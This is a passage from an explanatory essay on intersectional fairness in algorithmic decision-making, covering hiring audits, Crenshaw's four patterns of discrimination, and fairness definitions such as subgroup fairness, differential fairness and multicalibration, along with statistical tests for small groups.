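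Part of the increase from 25.9 percent to 35.4 and 43.8 percent also comes from a stricter standard. The test compares each group with the one that has the highest recommendation rate, and dividing people into smaller groups tends to raise that rate. Suppose a hiring tool recommends 50 percent of Black applicants, 64 percent of white men and 56 percent of white women for a position, with equal numbers of white men and women applying. Black applicants pass when compared with the white average of 60 percent, because 50 is 83 percent of 60, but fail when compared with white men, because 50 is only 78 percent of 64.

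Bommasani and colleagues had no independent measure of how well applicants would do the job, so they can't say how equally able applicants would have fared. Résumé audits avoid this limitation. About 60 percent of applicants did not report their race, and the results may not extend to software that reads résumés. Still, the gaps cannot have come from names, so removing names from applications would not have prevented them.

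### Black men, tallies and Crenshaw's four patterns

Black women did better than Black men in Wilson and Caliskan's tests and in GPT-3.5's scores, and at least as well in employers' callbacks overall and in pymetrics' recommendations. These results are strong evidence against a simple tally of disadvantages, which counts one for a Black man and two for a Black woman because it assumes that being male is always an advantage.

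Crenshaw's theory does not depend on that assumption, since she never claimed that people with more disadvantaged identities always do worse. Black men also face stereotypes specific to their combination of race and gender. Wilson and Caliskan cite earlier research on employers who associated Black male applicants with crime. If such a stereotype affects the results, being male makes a Black applicant's position worse. The invisibility hypothesis suggests a similar result, because people who picture a man as the typical Black person would apply hostile ideas about Black people most readily to men. None of these audits tested either explanation directly.

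Of Crenshaw's four patterns, the pymetrics results best fit the one in which Black women's experience is very similar to Black men's, because race made a large difference and gender made almost none. Employers' callbacks across all jobs are also closest to this pattern, though the gap for Black women was somewhat smaller. All four patterns describe harm, so none fits GPT-3.5's scores, which favored Black women, or the newer models that favor both women and Black candidates. These cases support the separate hypothesis that the direction of bias varies by setting.

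Disadvantages did accumulate in *Compounding Disadvantage*, the audit of explanations for Indian and American students, where the gaps were larger than the separate attributes predict. This resembles Crenshaw's fourth pattern, discrimination that is not the sum of its parts. One guess is that models may behave differently in this task than in hiring because developers have done less to prevent explanations pitched too low, perhaps because this is a less familiar kind of bias than rejecting a Black applicant.

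In the field experiment, the results for management jobs most closely fit Crenshaw's objection to the "but for" test. Employers called Black women back 4.6 percentage points less often than white men. The gap was 5.1 points for Black men and 3.3 points for white women, so changing only a Black woman's race would have narrowed her gap by just 1.3 points, and changing only her sex would not have narrowed it at all. A court that required her to prove discrimination by race alone or sex alone could therefore miss most of the discrimination.

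## Fairness definitions that cover combinations of groups

Single-category checks can miss failures such as the adverse impact of pymetrics' models on Black women. Computer scientists have therefore proposed definitions of fairness that also require a model to treat combinations of groups fairly. The definitions differ mainly in how they handle very small groups and in whether they require similar outcomes or accurate predictions.

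Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues (2024), in *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness*, summarize the ordinary definition as a condition that must hold for every group *G*:

|*m*(*G*) − *m*| < *γ*

Here *m*(*G*) is the model's performance on the group, *m* is its performance on everyone, and *γ* is a small margin. Performance can mean accuracy, the share of people accepted or some other rate. With a margin of 0.05, a model that is 85 percent accurate overall must be between 80 and 90 percent accurate for each group. The formula does not specify which groups to check, and developers have usually listed a few broad ones, such as women or Black people.

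### Fairness gerrymandering

Suppose 400 people apply for loans, and a bank's model accepts all the Black men and white women but nobody else.

| Accepted | Men | Women | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black applicants | 100 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 100 of 200 |
| White applicants | 0 of 100 | 100 of 100 | 100 of 200 |
| All | 100 of 200 | 100 of 200 | 200 of 400 |

A model can have a 50 percent acceptance rate for men, women, Black applicants and white applicants while rejecting every Black woman and every white man. It would pass any fairness check that compares acceptance rates by race or gender alone, however small the allowed difference. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2018) use this pattern in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* to introduce fairness gerrymandering, which can arise by accident or on purpose.

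The disparity in this example comes entirely from the interaction between race and gender. Being a woman raises the acceptance rate by 100 points among white applicants, and being Black raises it by 100 points among men. If these effects simply added, the rate for Black women would be an impossible 200 percent, but it is zero. Single-category averages can mask a disparity without any interaction, but when the four groups are the same size, only an interaction can hide it completely. If the effects of race and gender were additive, at least one of those averages would show a gap.

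### Subgroup fairness

One remedy is to check more groups. A fairness requirement can't cover every possible group, however, because any imperfect model is unfair to the group made up of the people it misclassified, as Kearns and colleagues point out. They therefore require fairness only for groups that a simple rule can define using protected attributes. One possible collection contains all groups defined by combinations of attributes, such as Black women over 40. A richer collection contains groups defined by a weighted sum of attributes, where everyone whose sum is above some cutoff belongs to the group. Subgroup fairness requires fairness across a large collection of this kind.

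Kearns and colleagues also multiply each group's gap by the group's share of the population:

share of population in *G* × |rate for *G* − overall rate| ≤ *γ*

In the loan example, Black women are 25 percent of applicants and their acceptance rate is 50 points below the overall rate, so the weighted gap is 0.125. This equals the 50 Black women who would have received loans at the overall rate, divided by all 400 applicants.

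A second version of the condition uses the false positive rate, which is how often the model predicts yes when the right answer is no. The share in the formula then counts only group members for whom the right answer is no.

Checking one group takes a simple calculation, but ten two-valued attributes define 59,048 groups, counting both the 1,024 full combinations and broader groups such as all women or all Black women. The main obstacle to checking them all is computing time, not lack of data, because the sample needed to estimate all their rates grows only in proportion to the number of attributes.

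Kearns and colleagues proved that searching for a violated group is essentially as hard as weak agnostic learning, in which an algorithm must find a rule that predicts a label at least slightly better than chance whenever the collection contains such a rule. If the labels are the model's decisions, a violated group makes them easier to predict from protected attributes alone. In the loan example, guessing "rejected" for Black women and "accepted" for everyone else is correct for 300 of the 400 applicants, compared with 200 for random guessing. When a model accepts half of all applicants, the accuracy such guesses can reach is 50 percent plus twice the group's weighted gap, so a gap of 0.125 allows 75 percent accuracy. Conversely, a rule that predicts the decisions well must separate people whom the model treats differently.

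Under standard assumptions in computer science, no fast algorithm can solve this learning problem in every case, even for plain combinations of attributes. No fast audit is therefore guaranteed to find a group for which the model violates the condition. Ordinary methods such as logistic regression still often succeed on real datasets. Finding a group with a large gap proves that the model violates the condition, but the model may still violate it if the search finds no such group.

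### The game between Learner and Auditor

To train a model that meets the condition, Kearns and colleagues set up a repeated game between two algorithms. The Learner chooses the classifier with the lowest error. The Auditor then searches for the group with the largest weighted gap and, if the gap exceeds the margin, imposes a penalty for it. In the next round the Learner minimizes its error plus all the penalties imposed, so mistakes that widen that gap are penalized more heavily. The Auditor then searches again, now examining the average behavior of all the classifiers chosen so far.

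The result is a collection of classifiers, and the system picks one at random for each decision. Two people with identical records can therefore receive different answers. Kearns and colleagues proved that one version of the game needs only a reasonable number of steps to get close to the lowest error the fairness condition allows, if both players can solve their learning problems. Their experiment used a simpler version that is guaranteed to get there eventually, but not within a reasonable number of steps.

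The experiment used data on 1,994 US communities to predict which were among the 30 percent with the most violent crime. The Learner could use 122 features. The Auditor could define groups from 18 of them that concerned race or related matters, such as the racial makeup of the residents and the police force. Labeling every community low-crime would give an error rate of about 30 percent.

Most runs settled within about 8,000 rounds. The trade-offs ranged from an error rate of about 12 percent with a weighted gap of 0.025 to an error rate of about 21 percent with no gap that the Auditor could find. Removing all detectable unfairness therefore eliminated about half of the model's advantage over the trivial prediction. A weighted gap of 0.025 can be serious for a small group. If low-crime communities in the group made up 10 percent of the dataset, their false positive rate would differ from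 the overall rate by 25 percentage points.

The experiment shows that the method can work on real data, but its setting differs considerably from the problem Crenshaw described. The "individuals" were whole communities, and the groups were defined by weighted sums of statistics and need not match any social category. Kearns and colleagues also measured error and fairness on the training data, so the figures don't show how well the results would hold for new communities.

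### The objection to weighting by size

Multiplying the gap by group size lets a model perform badly for a small group and still pass. Himmelreich and colleagues give the example of a model that is 85 percent accurate overall but only 15 percent accurate for a group that makes up 1 percent of the data. The weighted gap is 0.7 × 0.01 = 0.007, so the model passes with any margin above that. With a margin of 0.01, groups smaller than 1 percent have no protection, because even a gap of 100 percentage points would be acceptable.

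They then suppose that a developer collects more data until the group makes up 20 percent of the total, and they report a new weighted gap of 0.014. That appears to be a slip, since 0.7 × 0.2 is 0.14. Overall accuracy also could not stay at 85 percent, because a model that is wrong about 85 percent of a fifth of the data can be at most 83 percent accurate overall. If accuracy for everyone else stayed the same, overall accuracy would fall to about 72 percent and the weighted gap would be about 0.11. This corrected figure strengthens the objection, because measured unfairness rises about sixteenfold even though the model treats nobody worse than before.

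Error rates from the Gender Shades audit of face software illustrate the problem. Darker women were about 21 percent of the audit's benchmark, and IBM's error rate for them was 22.6 points above its overall rate, a weighted gap of 0.048. In the older IJB-A benchmark, darker women were 4.4 percent of the faces. If IBM's error rate for each subgroup had been the same on that benchmark, the gap for darker women would have been larger, at 29.6 points, but the weighted gap would have been only 0.013.

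Himmelreich and colleagues argue that a fairness standard should not be lower for some groups than for others, especially since disadvantaged groups tend to be underrepresented in data. They add that the weighting discourages developers from collecting more data about small groups. To test this, they trained models with 10 to 100 percent of a small group's records and calculated the weighted gap each time. In census and bank datasets, the gap grew for every small group as its records were added. In a medical survey and a dataset of Titanic passengers, it grew for nearly all small groups, at least at first. When they added records for everyone in proportion, the gap stayed about the same or shrank.

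This second complaint is fairly easy to answer, because the definition by Kearns and colleagues uses a group's share of the underlying population, which doesn't change when a developer collects extra records. A developer who oversamples a small group can use its population share rather than its share of the dataset. The complaint about unequal standards remains, because the group may really be 1 percent of the population.

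### The statistical reply

Kearns and colleagues weight each group's gap by the group's size because rates for small groups are unreliable. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 people and a model accepts half of them. The acceptance rate typically varies by chance by about 16 percentage points in a group of 10 people, compared with about 2 points in a group of 500. Without weighting, an auditor who checks thousands of small groups will find many large gaps that are due to chance. Multiplying by the group's share of the dataset reduces the typical chance variation to 0.0016 for the small group and 0.011 for the large one, so a single margin can be used for every group without constantly flagging chance gaps.

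Another argument for the weighting is ethical, since a weighted gap measures how many people are affected and reducing the largest one therefore helps the most people. *An Intersectional Definition of Fairness*, which raised the objection to size weighting six years before Himmelreich and colleagues, acknowledges this argument but replies that adding up benefits this way can leave a minority very badly off.

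The statistical reply is convincing for a group of 10 people but much less so for a large dataset. In a sample of a million, a 1 percent group has 10,000 members, and chance moves its acceptance rate by only about half a percentage point. The formula still allows that group a gap 50 times as large as the gap it allows a group containing half the population. This ratio stays the same with a smaller margin. At a margin of 0.001, the 1 percent group could have a 10-point gap, while half the population could have a gap of only 0.2 points.

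Uncertainty about a group is a reason to withhold judgment, even in a small dataset, but the weighted condition lets the model pass. Himmelreich and colleagues prefer hypothesis tests that hold every group to the same minimum standard.

### Differential fairness

In *An Intersectional Definition of Fairness*, James Foulds and colleagues propose a definition called differential fairness, which ignores group size. It limits the ratio between the probabilities of an outcome for any two intersectional groups:

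*e*^(−*ε*) ≤ P(outcome | group 1) / P(outcome | group 2) ≤ *e*^*ε*

A smaller *ε* means a fairer model. If *ε* is zero, every group has the same chance of every outcome. If *ε* is 1.10, the natural logarithm of 3, one group may be up to three times as likely as another to get a loan. The four-fifths rule used by US regulators corresponds to an *ε* of about 0.22, but the rule applies only to the favorable outcome.

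An ordinary ratio test can give different results depending on whether it counts successes or failures. Differential fairness avoids this problem because it applies to every outcome. Suppose a lender accepts 98 percent of white men and 90 percent of Black women. The ratio of acceptance rates is 0.92, which satisfies the four-fifths rule. But the lender rejects 2 percent of the men and 10 percent of the women, a ratio of 5, so *ε* is 1.61.

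Foulds and colleagues illustrate the definition with an imaginary university, using numbers adapted from a medical study of kidney stones.

| Admitted (percent) | Gender A | Gender B | Both genders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race 1 | 93.1 | 86.7 | 88.2 |
| Race 2 | 73.0 | 68.8 | 72.0 |
| Both races | 78.0 | 82.6 | |

Gender A has a higher admission rate within each race but a lower one overall, because most applicants of gender A belong to race 2, which has lower admission rates. The largest ratio is between rejection rates. The university rejects 31.2 percent of applicants of race 2 and gender B but only 6.9 percent of those of race 1 and gender A, which gives an *ε* of 1.51. For gender alone *ε* is 0.23, and for race alone it is 0.87.

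Both single-attribute values are lower than the combined one, and Foulds and colleagues proved that they can never be higher. The rate for all women is a weighted average of the rates for Black women, white women and so on, so it must fall within their range. A limit on the ratios between the smallest groups therefore also limits the ratios between the larger groups that contain them. The reverse does not hold, as the gerrymandering example shows. There, *ε* is zero for race and zero for gender but infinite for the combination, because the model accepts everyone in two groups and nobody in the others.

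With this guarantee, an auditor working with ten two-valued attributes can check the 1,024 full combinations and ignore the other 58,024 groups. The size-weighted condition lacks this property, because splitting a group produces smaller groups with lower weights. In data on US criminal defendants, Foulds and colleagues found a weighted gap of 0.066 for gender alone but 0.060 for race and gender combined. The ordinary definition, which uses unweighted differences, has the property by the same averaging argument, so the property does not depend on using ratios.

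### What differential fairness costs

Foulds and colleagues trained neural networks with a penalty on *ε*. On census data, where the task was to predict income, the penalty reduced *ε* from 1.65 to 0.43 and accuracy from 83.9 to 81.1 percent. On the data about criminal defendants, it reduced *ε* from 0.77 to 0.18 and accuracy from 70.0 to 68.6 percent.

These values of *ε* come from the probabilities the model assigned. When calculated from its final yes-or-no predictions, *ε* on the census data fell only from 2.12 to 1.60, so one group could still be about five times as likely as another to receive some prediction. On the defendant data, *ε* fell proportionally much more, from 0.90 to 0.21. Developers who use a model to make decisions should therefore calculate *ε* from those decisions.

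Small groups also make *ε* unreliable. If a model accepts one of 20 people in one group and two of 20 in another, the ratio of their acceptance rates is 2, although one more acceptance would make them equal. If it accepts nobody in a group, *ε* is infinite unless the analyst adds a small artificial count. Foulds and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs a reasonable amount of data for every intersectional group. They consider this manageable because they have two or three attributes in mind, which usually means between 4 and 32 groups. Himmelreich and colleagues are less optimistic, calculating that a European audit covering ethnicity, nationality, gender and three other attributes could involve 2,592 groups.

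Differential fairness requires similar outcomes even when groups differ in measured qualifications or risk. Foulds and colleagues argue that such differences often result from racism, poverty and other structural disadvantages. They also offer a second measure for people who want to judge only the bias that the algorithm adds, which subtracts the *ε* already present in the data from the *ε* of the model. They describe this measure as the more politically conservative of the two.

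### Multicalibration

A third approach requires accurate predictions instead of similar outcomes. A model is calibrated if its predicted probabilities match how often the predicted events happen. For example, of the people it gives a 70 percent chance of repaying a loan, about 70 percent repay. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) introduces multicalibration, which extends this requirement to every sufficiently large group that a simple computation on the available data can identify.

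A lender's predictions can be calibrated for a poor neighborhood as a whole and still be unfair to many of its residents. Suppose 30 percent of residents would repay a loan, and the lender gives every one of them a 30 percent chance. The prediction is right on average. But if a quarter of the residents have steady jobs and 90 percent of that quarter would repay, the lender greatly underestimates their chances. Multicalibration rules this out if the data include employment. It protects Black women in the same way if the data include race and gender, and it also covers groups that no law mentions.

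The training method repeatedly searches for a group whose members received similar predictions that were too high or too low on average, then shifts those predictions. Large corrections also make the model more accurate, so fairness in this sense barely reduces accuracy. Finding the groups is as hard as weak agnostic learning, as it is for subgroup fairness.

Multicalibration does not weight groups by size. It fully protects every group above a minimum size but excludes smaller groups, even those just below the minimum. Small groups therefore still pose a statistical problem, because lowering the minimum from 20 percent of the population to 1 percent requires about 90 times as much data under the bound that Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove.

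The larger disagreement with differential fairness is about data that reflect discrimination. If Black women repay loans less often because discrimination has lowered their wages, a multicalibrated model will predict this correctly, and a lender that uses its predictions may reject more of them. That would be unfair under differential fairness. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues say that their definition does not address past discrimination and that preferential treatment may sometimes be appropriate. The seniority rule in DeGraffenreid raised a similar issue, since General Motors could apply it accurately to hiring dates that reflected earlier exclusion.

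### Correcting for missing people

The definitions so far are ways to evaluate or constrain a model. Diana and Tolbert (2024), in *Correcting Underrepresentation and Intersectional Bias for Classification*, instead try to repair the training data. They consider datasets that leave out successful members of some groups, as college records do when capable applicants from disadvantaged groups are not admitted. Their method also needs a small unbiased sample. One possible source is the City University of New York's open admissions program in the 1970s, which guaranteed every high school graduate a place.

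The algorithm compares the two datasets to estimate what share of each group's successful members the biased one kept, then gives more weight to those who remain. For an intersectional group, it multiplies the shares for the separate groups and divides by the overall share. Suppose the biased dataset kept 80 percent of all successful people, 60 percent of successful Black people and 70 percent of successful women. The estimate for Black women is 0.6 × 0.7 / 0.8, or 52.5 percent, so each successful Black woman in that dataset counts as about 1.9 people.

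With this shortcut, the algorithm needs only 11 rates for ten groups, instead of one for each of 1,024 combinations. But it assumes that no bias specifically affected Black women. If there were equal numbers of successful Black men and women, the rate of 60 percent for Black people could mean that the dataset kept 95 percent of the men and 25 percent of the women. Each remaining Black woman should then count as four people, so a weight of 1.9 would restore the group to less than half its true size.

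Diana and Tolbert say that their model is closer to the additive account of intersectionality than to the interactive one. The model multiplies rates, so the effects add only on a logarithmic scale. It still rules out, by assumption, Crenshaw's fourth pattern, discrimination against Black women as such. They defend the underlying assumption partly by noting that knowing someone's sex reveals little about their race. That is reasonable for the whole population, but the method also requires race and sex to remain unrelated among the successful people who stayed in the dataset, and discrimination aimed at Black women would break that condition.

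In experiments on three datasets, models trained on the reweighted data were about as accurate as models trained on unbiased data for two datasets, and slightly less accurate for the third. These results don't test the disputed assumption very well, because Diana and Tolbert created the bias themselves by removing successful people at a separate random rate for each group, without removing extra people from particular combinations of groups. They also reported accuracy for groups such as women and Black people, but not for Black women. A user with enough Black women in the unbiased sample could estimate their rate directly and compare it with the product.

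### Work from 2025 and 2026

The definitions above were mostly designed for yes-or-no decisions or probabilities. *Intersectional Divergence* (2025) extends the idea to models that predict other numbers, such as incomes or risk scores, where some errors matter more than others. For example, a financial firm may care most about recognizing high-risk clients. Two groups can have the same average error even if the model makes its worst mistakes on high-risk clients in only one of them.

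The measure assigns each true value a relevance between 0 and 1. At each relevance cutoff, it uses only the cases with relevance at or above that cutoff and calculates the difference in average squared error between the worst-predicted and best-predicted intersectional groups. It then averages this difference over all cutoffs. If the difference is 2 for the lower half of the cutoffs and 12 for the upper half, the result is 7.

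A model trained to minimize this number directly could close the gap by making worse predictions for the best-served group. The proposed training method instead reduces the errors of every group except the best-served one. Each group's error is an average over its own members, so small groups count as much as large ones. However, few members of a small group may remain at the highest cutoffs, where the estimates are least reliable.

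In the 2026 study of pymetrics' models, pooling positions hid adverse impact, which suggests that protected attributes alone may not define the right groups. Multicalibration can cover such cases because its collection of groups can include "Black women who applied for this position." A size-weighted condition applied to the pooled data would almost certainly miss them, because the average position received about 2,400 of the 4.2 million applications. Even if a model accepted nobody from a group at such a position, the weighted gap would be below 0.0006.

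## Choosing which groups to test and measuring small ones

Anyone checking whether a model is fair to combinations of groups has to choose the groups and find enough data on each. Each added attribute makes finding enough data harder because it splits the data further. With *n* two-valued attributes there are 2^*n* full combinations, so each new attribute doubles the number of groups and halves their average size. Himmelreich and colleagues count 2,592 groups for a European audit by combining three two-valued attributes, three genders, nine ethnic backgrounds and twelve nationalities (2 × 2 × 2 × 3 × 9 × 12). They left out age, and adding it in four bands would raise the total to 10,368.

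An audit of 10,000 people would average about four people in each of the 2,592 groups. Real populations are uneven, so many groups would be empty.

### How much ten people can show

Suppose a model is correct for 70 percent of the people tested in some group. The standard error of that figure is √(*m*(1 − *m*)/*n*), where *m* is the measured accuracy and *n* is the number of people tested. Adding and subtracting 1.64 standard errors from *m* gives a 90 percent confidence interval, a range of plausible values for the model's true accuracy.

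| People tested | Standard error (points) | Interval (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.4 | 67.6 to 72.4 |
| 100 | 4.6 | 62.5 to 77.5 |
| 10 | 14.5 | 46.2 to 93.8 |

If a model is tested on only ten people from a group and gets seven right, its true accuracy for that group could be below 50 percent or close to 100 percent. Most fairness metrics require a single figure for each group, but "70 percent" tells an auditor little about how well the model works for this one.

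Himmelreich and colleagues propose two tests that use the whole interval. Both require the model to reach a minimum accuracy for every group. In the optimist's test, the auditor presumes the model is adequate and fails it only if the top of some group's interval is below the minimum. In the pessimist's test, the auditor presumes the model is inadequate and passes it only if the bottom of every group's interval is above the minimum.

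If the minimum is 60 percent, the groups of 1,000 and 100 pass both tests. The group of ten passes the optimist's test, because 93.8 is above 60, but fails the pessimist's, because 46.2 is below it. In a group this small, the result usually depends on the presumption, since the model passes the optimist's test with as few as four correct predictions out of ten and fails the pessimist's with as many as eight.

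### Who has to supply the evidence

Under the optimist's test, anyone who suspects that the model fails a small group must find enough members of the group to prove it. Tommie Moore was in this position when she sued Hughes Helicopters. Under the pessimist's test, the developer must find them. One reason to put the burden on developers is that they usually have better access to data. Himmelreich and colleagues suggest that the pessimist's test may suit riskier uses.

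They also worry that the optimist's test rewards ignorance, since a developer who collects no further data on a group can't fail because of that group. They trained models on 18 datasets and gradually added records from the group closest to failing. The highest minimum accuracy that the models could meet under the optimist's test generally rose, because the models improved. This is mildly reassuring, but they scored the models partly on records used in training, and the result doesn't solve the problem of a developer who never collects the records.

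The pessimist's test can require very large samples. If a model's measured accuracy is 70 percent and the minimum is 60 percent, each group needs at least 57 people. For 2,592 groups of equal size, that is about 148,000 people. Raising the minimum to 65 percent increases the number per group to 226. A useful model could fail only because nobody can find 57 people in some group. Rejecting the model may not help that group if the alternative is a worse model or a biased human.

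Both tests check whether accuracy is high enough for everyone, not whether it is equal. A model that is 95 percent accurate for white men and 75 percent accurate for Black women could pass if the minimum were 70 percent, so an auditor who cares about the 20-point gap would need another test. Himmelreich and colleagues deliberately chose a minimum standard, drawing on philosophers who think justice requires everyone to have enough.

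The formula also fails for the smallest groups. If a model is right about the only member of a group, the standard error is zero, and the model passes the pessimist's test for that group at any minimum accuracy below 100 percent. In one of the datasets, the lower limit on accuracy for another single-member group was minus 10.6 percent.

Running thousands of tests also produces false alarms. If a model's true accuracy were exactly at the minimum for all 2,592 groups, the optimist's test would wrongly flag about 130 of them. The standard remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests. Here it would widen the margin from 1.64 to about 4.1 standard errors, making failures in small groups even harder to prove.

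### Borrowing data from similar groups

A Bayesian model can reduce the uncertainty by combining a group's data with a prior, which describes the values that are plausible before anyone sees the data. James Foulds and colleagues, who proposed differential fairness, have used Bayesian models to estimate fairness metrics from sparse data. When the prior for one group comes from the results of other groups, statisticians call the method pooling. The shrinkage in MAIHDA is an example.

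Suppose the separate effects of race and gender predict that a model will be 70 percent accurate for Black women, and that groups' accuracy typically differs from such predictions by about five points. If the model is right about only 40 percent of the Black women tested, the pooled estimate would be about 67 percent if the auditor tested 10 of them, 54 percent with 100 and 42 percent with 1,000. With only ten people, the pooled estimate leaves out most of the shortfall, whether it comes from chance or from a problem specific to Black women.

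Himmelreich and colleagues object that Bayesian models, though they may give more accurate estimates, don't allow the same statistical analysis and ethical evaluation as a confidence interval. This seems too harsh, since a Bayesian model also produces an interval, and an auditor could require the whole interval to lie above the minimum. A more serious problem is that the interval depends on an assumption about how similar the groups are, which is often what an intersectional audit is meant to determine.

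### A test that adapts to group size

*Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) avoids that assumption by analyzing each group separately. Its test compares the rate of favorable decisions in a group with the rate among everyone else, using the counts of favorable and unfavorable decisions inside and outside the group. If all four counts are at least 30, the auditor calculates an ordinary 95 percent confidence interval for the difference between the two rates. Otherwise the auditor uses a Bayesian interval with a flat prior, which amounts to adding one imaginary person to each count. If the interval excludes zero, the auditor reports a violation.

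The researchers applied both kinds of interval to a model that uses census data to predict whether people have high incomes. The table shows the difference between each group's rate of high-income predictions and everyone else's, in percentage points.

| Group | People | Ordinary interval | Bayesian interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Girls under 18, race "Other" | 2 | −20.4 to −19.2 | −19.0 to +48.8 |
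| Asian or Pacific Islander men over 65 | 12 | −27.1 to +4.1 | −17.6 to +17.6 |
| White women over 65 | 210 | −18.2 to −12.3 | −17.4 to −11.5 |
| Black people | 1,522 | −13.0 to −9.7 | −12.7 to −9.7 |

The ordinary interval for the two girls is far too narrow, for the same reason that a model can pass the pessimist's test after one correct prediction. The Bayesian interval better reflects the uncertainty. The methods nearly agree for the two larger groups.

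However, a flat prior can skew the estimate for a tiny group. The model predicted a high income for neither of the two girls, yet most of the Bayesian interval is above zero. The prior has the same effect as adding two more girls to the group, one with a favorable prediction and one without. This pulls the group's estimated rate toward 50 percent, while the rate for everyone else is about 20 percent. The strongest prior that Ferrara and colleagues built from the training data gave an interval from −19.5 to 0.0.

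Pooling assumes that related groups are alike, and gives more precise estimates if they are. The size-adaptive test with a flat prior doesn't use any resemblance between Black women and Black men, so data on one group can't improve its estimate for the other.

Ferrara and colleagues also calculated how strong a disparity must be for the test to detect it. If a model rejects 30 percent of people overall, the test detects a disparity in a group of ten only if the model rejects at least six of them. If the model rejects half of everyone, it must reject at least nine of the ten. When the overall rejection rate is 90 percent, which is common in hiring, the test can't detect discrimination against any group smaller than 35, even if the model rejects every member.

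The test therefore presumes that the model is fair unless the data show otherwise, so an auditor who finds no violation has not shown that the model is fair. The researchers compared the test with a fixed threshold of 10 points by splitting the data at random 20 times. For one small group of US criminal defendants, the threshold indicated a violation in roughly half the splits, while the new test never did. The new test is more consistent, but it may have found no violation only because the group had too few people to detect one.

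The opposite problem arises in very large groups, where the test can flag trivial differences. In a dataset of a million people divided into two equal groups, it would flag a gap of about 0.2 percentage points. An auditor should therefore report the size of the gap as well as the test result.

### Kong's dilemma

Testing fewer groups leaves more people in each, but someone has to decide which groups to leave out. Kong (2022) argues in *Are “Intersectionally Fair” AI Algorithms Really Fair to Women of Color?* that this creates a dilemma for anyone who defines intersectional fairness as equal statistics across subgroups.

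Developers who try to cover every subgroup have to keep splitting groups until each contains one person. Thirty attributes with two values each produce more than a billion groups, about three for every person in the United States. At that point developers are comparing individuals, and it is unclear how this would address bias against women of color in particular.

Kong argues that if developers stop splitting groups earlier, their choice of groups is arbitrary, which brings back fairness gerrymandering. The researchers Kong criticizes include Kearns and colleagues, who protect groups large enough to measure, and Hébert-Johnson and colleagues, who protect groups that a computation can identify. A group may be small in a dataset because of the oppression that the audit should detect.

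Kong gives the example of a company whose hiring model learns from the careers of past employees. Asian men with work visas and degrees from East Coast universities did well there, while Asian men with US citizenship and West Coast degrees did not, so the model prefers the first kind of applicant. The men with West Coast degrees may need protection, or their record at this company may be a coincidence. More data could show whether the pattern is real, but people would still have to decide whether a fairness rule should cover it.

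Kong objects to protecting only the attributes that the law protects, because the law changes, and protection for sexual orientation and gender identity is fairly new. Some groups are also missing from the data altogether. Sasha Costanza-Chock, who is nonbinary, has described airport body scanners that require the operator to select "male" or "female". Either choice can trigger an alarm for Costanza-Chock. An auditor can't compare false alarm rates for nonbinary travelers if the system has no category for them.

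Nobody needs to audit a billion groups, so the argument that groups can be split endlessly is less troubling than it sounds. The objection that the choice of groups is arbitrary is harder to answer, but a choice is arbitrary only if nobody can give a good reason for it. Two replies offer different kinds of reasons.

### Choosing groups by experiment

Wang, Ramaswamy and Russakovsky (2022), in *Towards Intersectionality in Machine Learning*, distinguish the groups that training should take into account from those that an auditor should check afterward. They trained an ordinary neural network and five fairness algorithms on 2018 California census data. They measured fairness by the largest gap between any two groups in the true positive rate, which they defined as the average probability of "yes" that the model assigns to people for whom "yes" is correct.

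In one experiment, researchers labeled Asian Americans and Pacific Islanders in training as a single group, as two groups or as more than ten, such as Hmong and Cambodian, and always measured the gap across the most detailed groups. The most detailed training labels did not always give the smallest gap. On data about travel time to work, the smallest gap was 0.03, from the algorithm by Kearns and colleagues trained with only two groups. Models may learn accidental patterns from small groups, and some groups may be similar enough to benefit from sharing data.

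Another experiment compared three ways of handling people who chose "Other" as their race: treating them as a separate group, assigning each person to the racial group of the most similar person in the data, or leaving them out of training. Keeping them separate usually worked best for predicting employment. No option was consistently best for predicting income, though two algorithms did better with reassignment. Background knowledge helps in choosing an option but is not enough on its own. In the 2000 census, for instance, 97 percent of people who chose "Other" also identified as Hispanic, which suggests that "Other" can be a real social group.

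Wang and colleagues conclude that developers should choose training labels by combining knowledge of the setting with experiments. For evaluation, they recommend using the most detailed groups available, with error bars and results for broader groups where the numbers are small. Their experiment on Asian Americans and Pacific Islanders included only groups with at least 300 people, so it provides little evidence about groups of ten people.

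They also question using the largest gap between groups to summarize results when there are many groups. True positive rates of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.8 have the same largest gap as rates of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.8, although the middle group is much better off in the second case. On the income data, one algorithm cut the gap among Black and white men and women from 13.9 to 2.8 points, but the group with the lowest share of high earners in the data still had an average rank of 3.0 out of 4, compared with 1.6 for the group with the highest share. A small disadvantage can accumulate if it recurs across many models.

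### Learning about Black women from other groups

A common remedy for groups with little data is to generate artificial examples. Wang and colleagues warn that this can be objectionable even when it works, and they compare some artificially altered faces to blackface. They explore whether a model can learn about an underrepresented group from groups that share one of its attributes.

They first trained each model on a single group, with the same number of people in each group, and tested every model on Black women. The scores are AUC, the percent chance that a model ranks a random person with the outcome above a random person without it. Guessing scores 50 and a perfect model scores 100.

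| Prediction task | Trained on Black women | White women | Black men | White men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 75 | 77 | 75 | 76 |
| Public health coverage | 74 | 71 | 73 | 72 |
| Travel time | 67 | 63 | 64 | 59 |

For predicting income, training on any group's data worked about equally well. For the other two tasks, data on Black women worked best, so the researchers tried training on a mixture of data on Black men and white women. For health coverage, replacing some of this data with data on Black women barely improved the score, which suggests that the model could learn nearly everything it needed from the other two groups. For travel time, the score was slightly higher when the training data included enough Black women. The confidence intervals mostly overlapped, so this is weak evidence that some patterns were specific to Black women.

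These results support pooling for some tasks and caution against it for others. However, the researchers chose the best mixture of data from Black men and white women by testing it on Black women, so the method still required data on Black women. A developer with only ten Black women in a dataset could not run this check reliably.

### Choosing groups by context and purpose

Angelina Wang, one of the three researchers, addresses the problem of endless splitting more directly in a later paper, *Identities are not Interchangeable* (2025). Wang argues that the problem is serious only in the abstract, because an audit's purpose narrows the choice of groups. Crenshaw needed to compare only Black and white men and women to make her point about discrimination law. Someone who wants to disprove a claim that a model is neutral may need to examine only one axis, while someone checking legal compliance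 needs the attributes that the relevant law protects.

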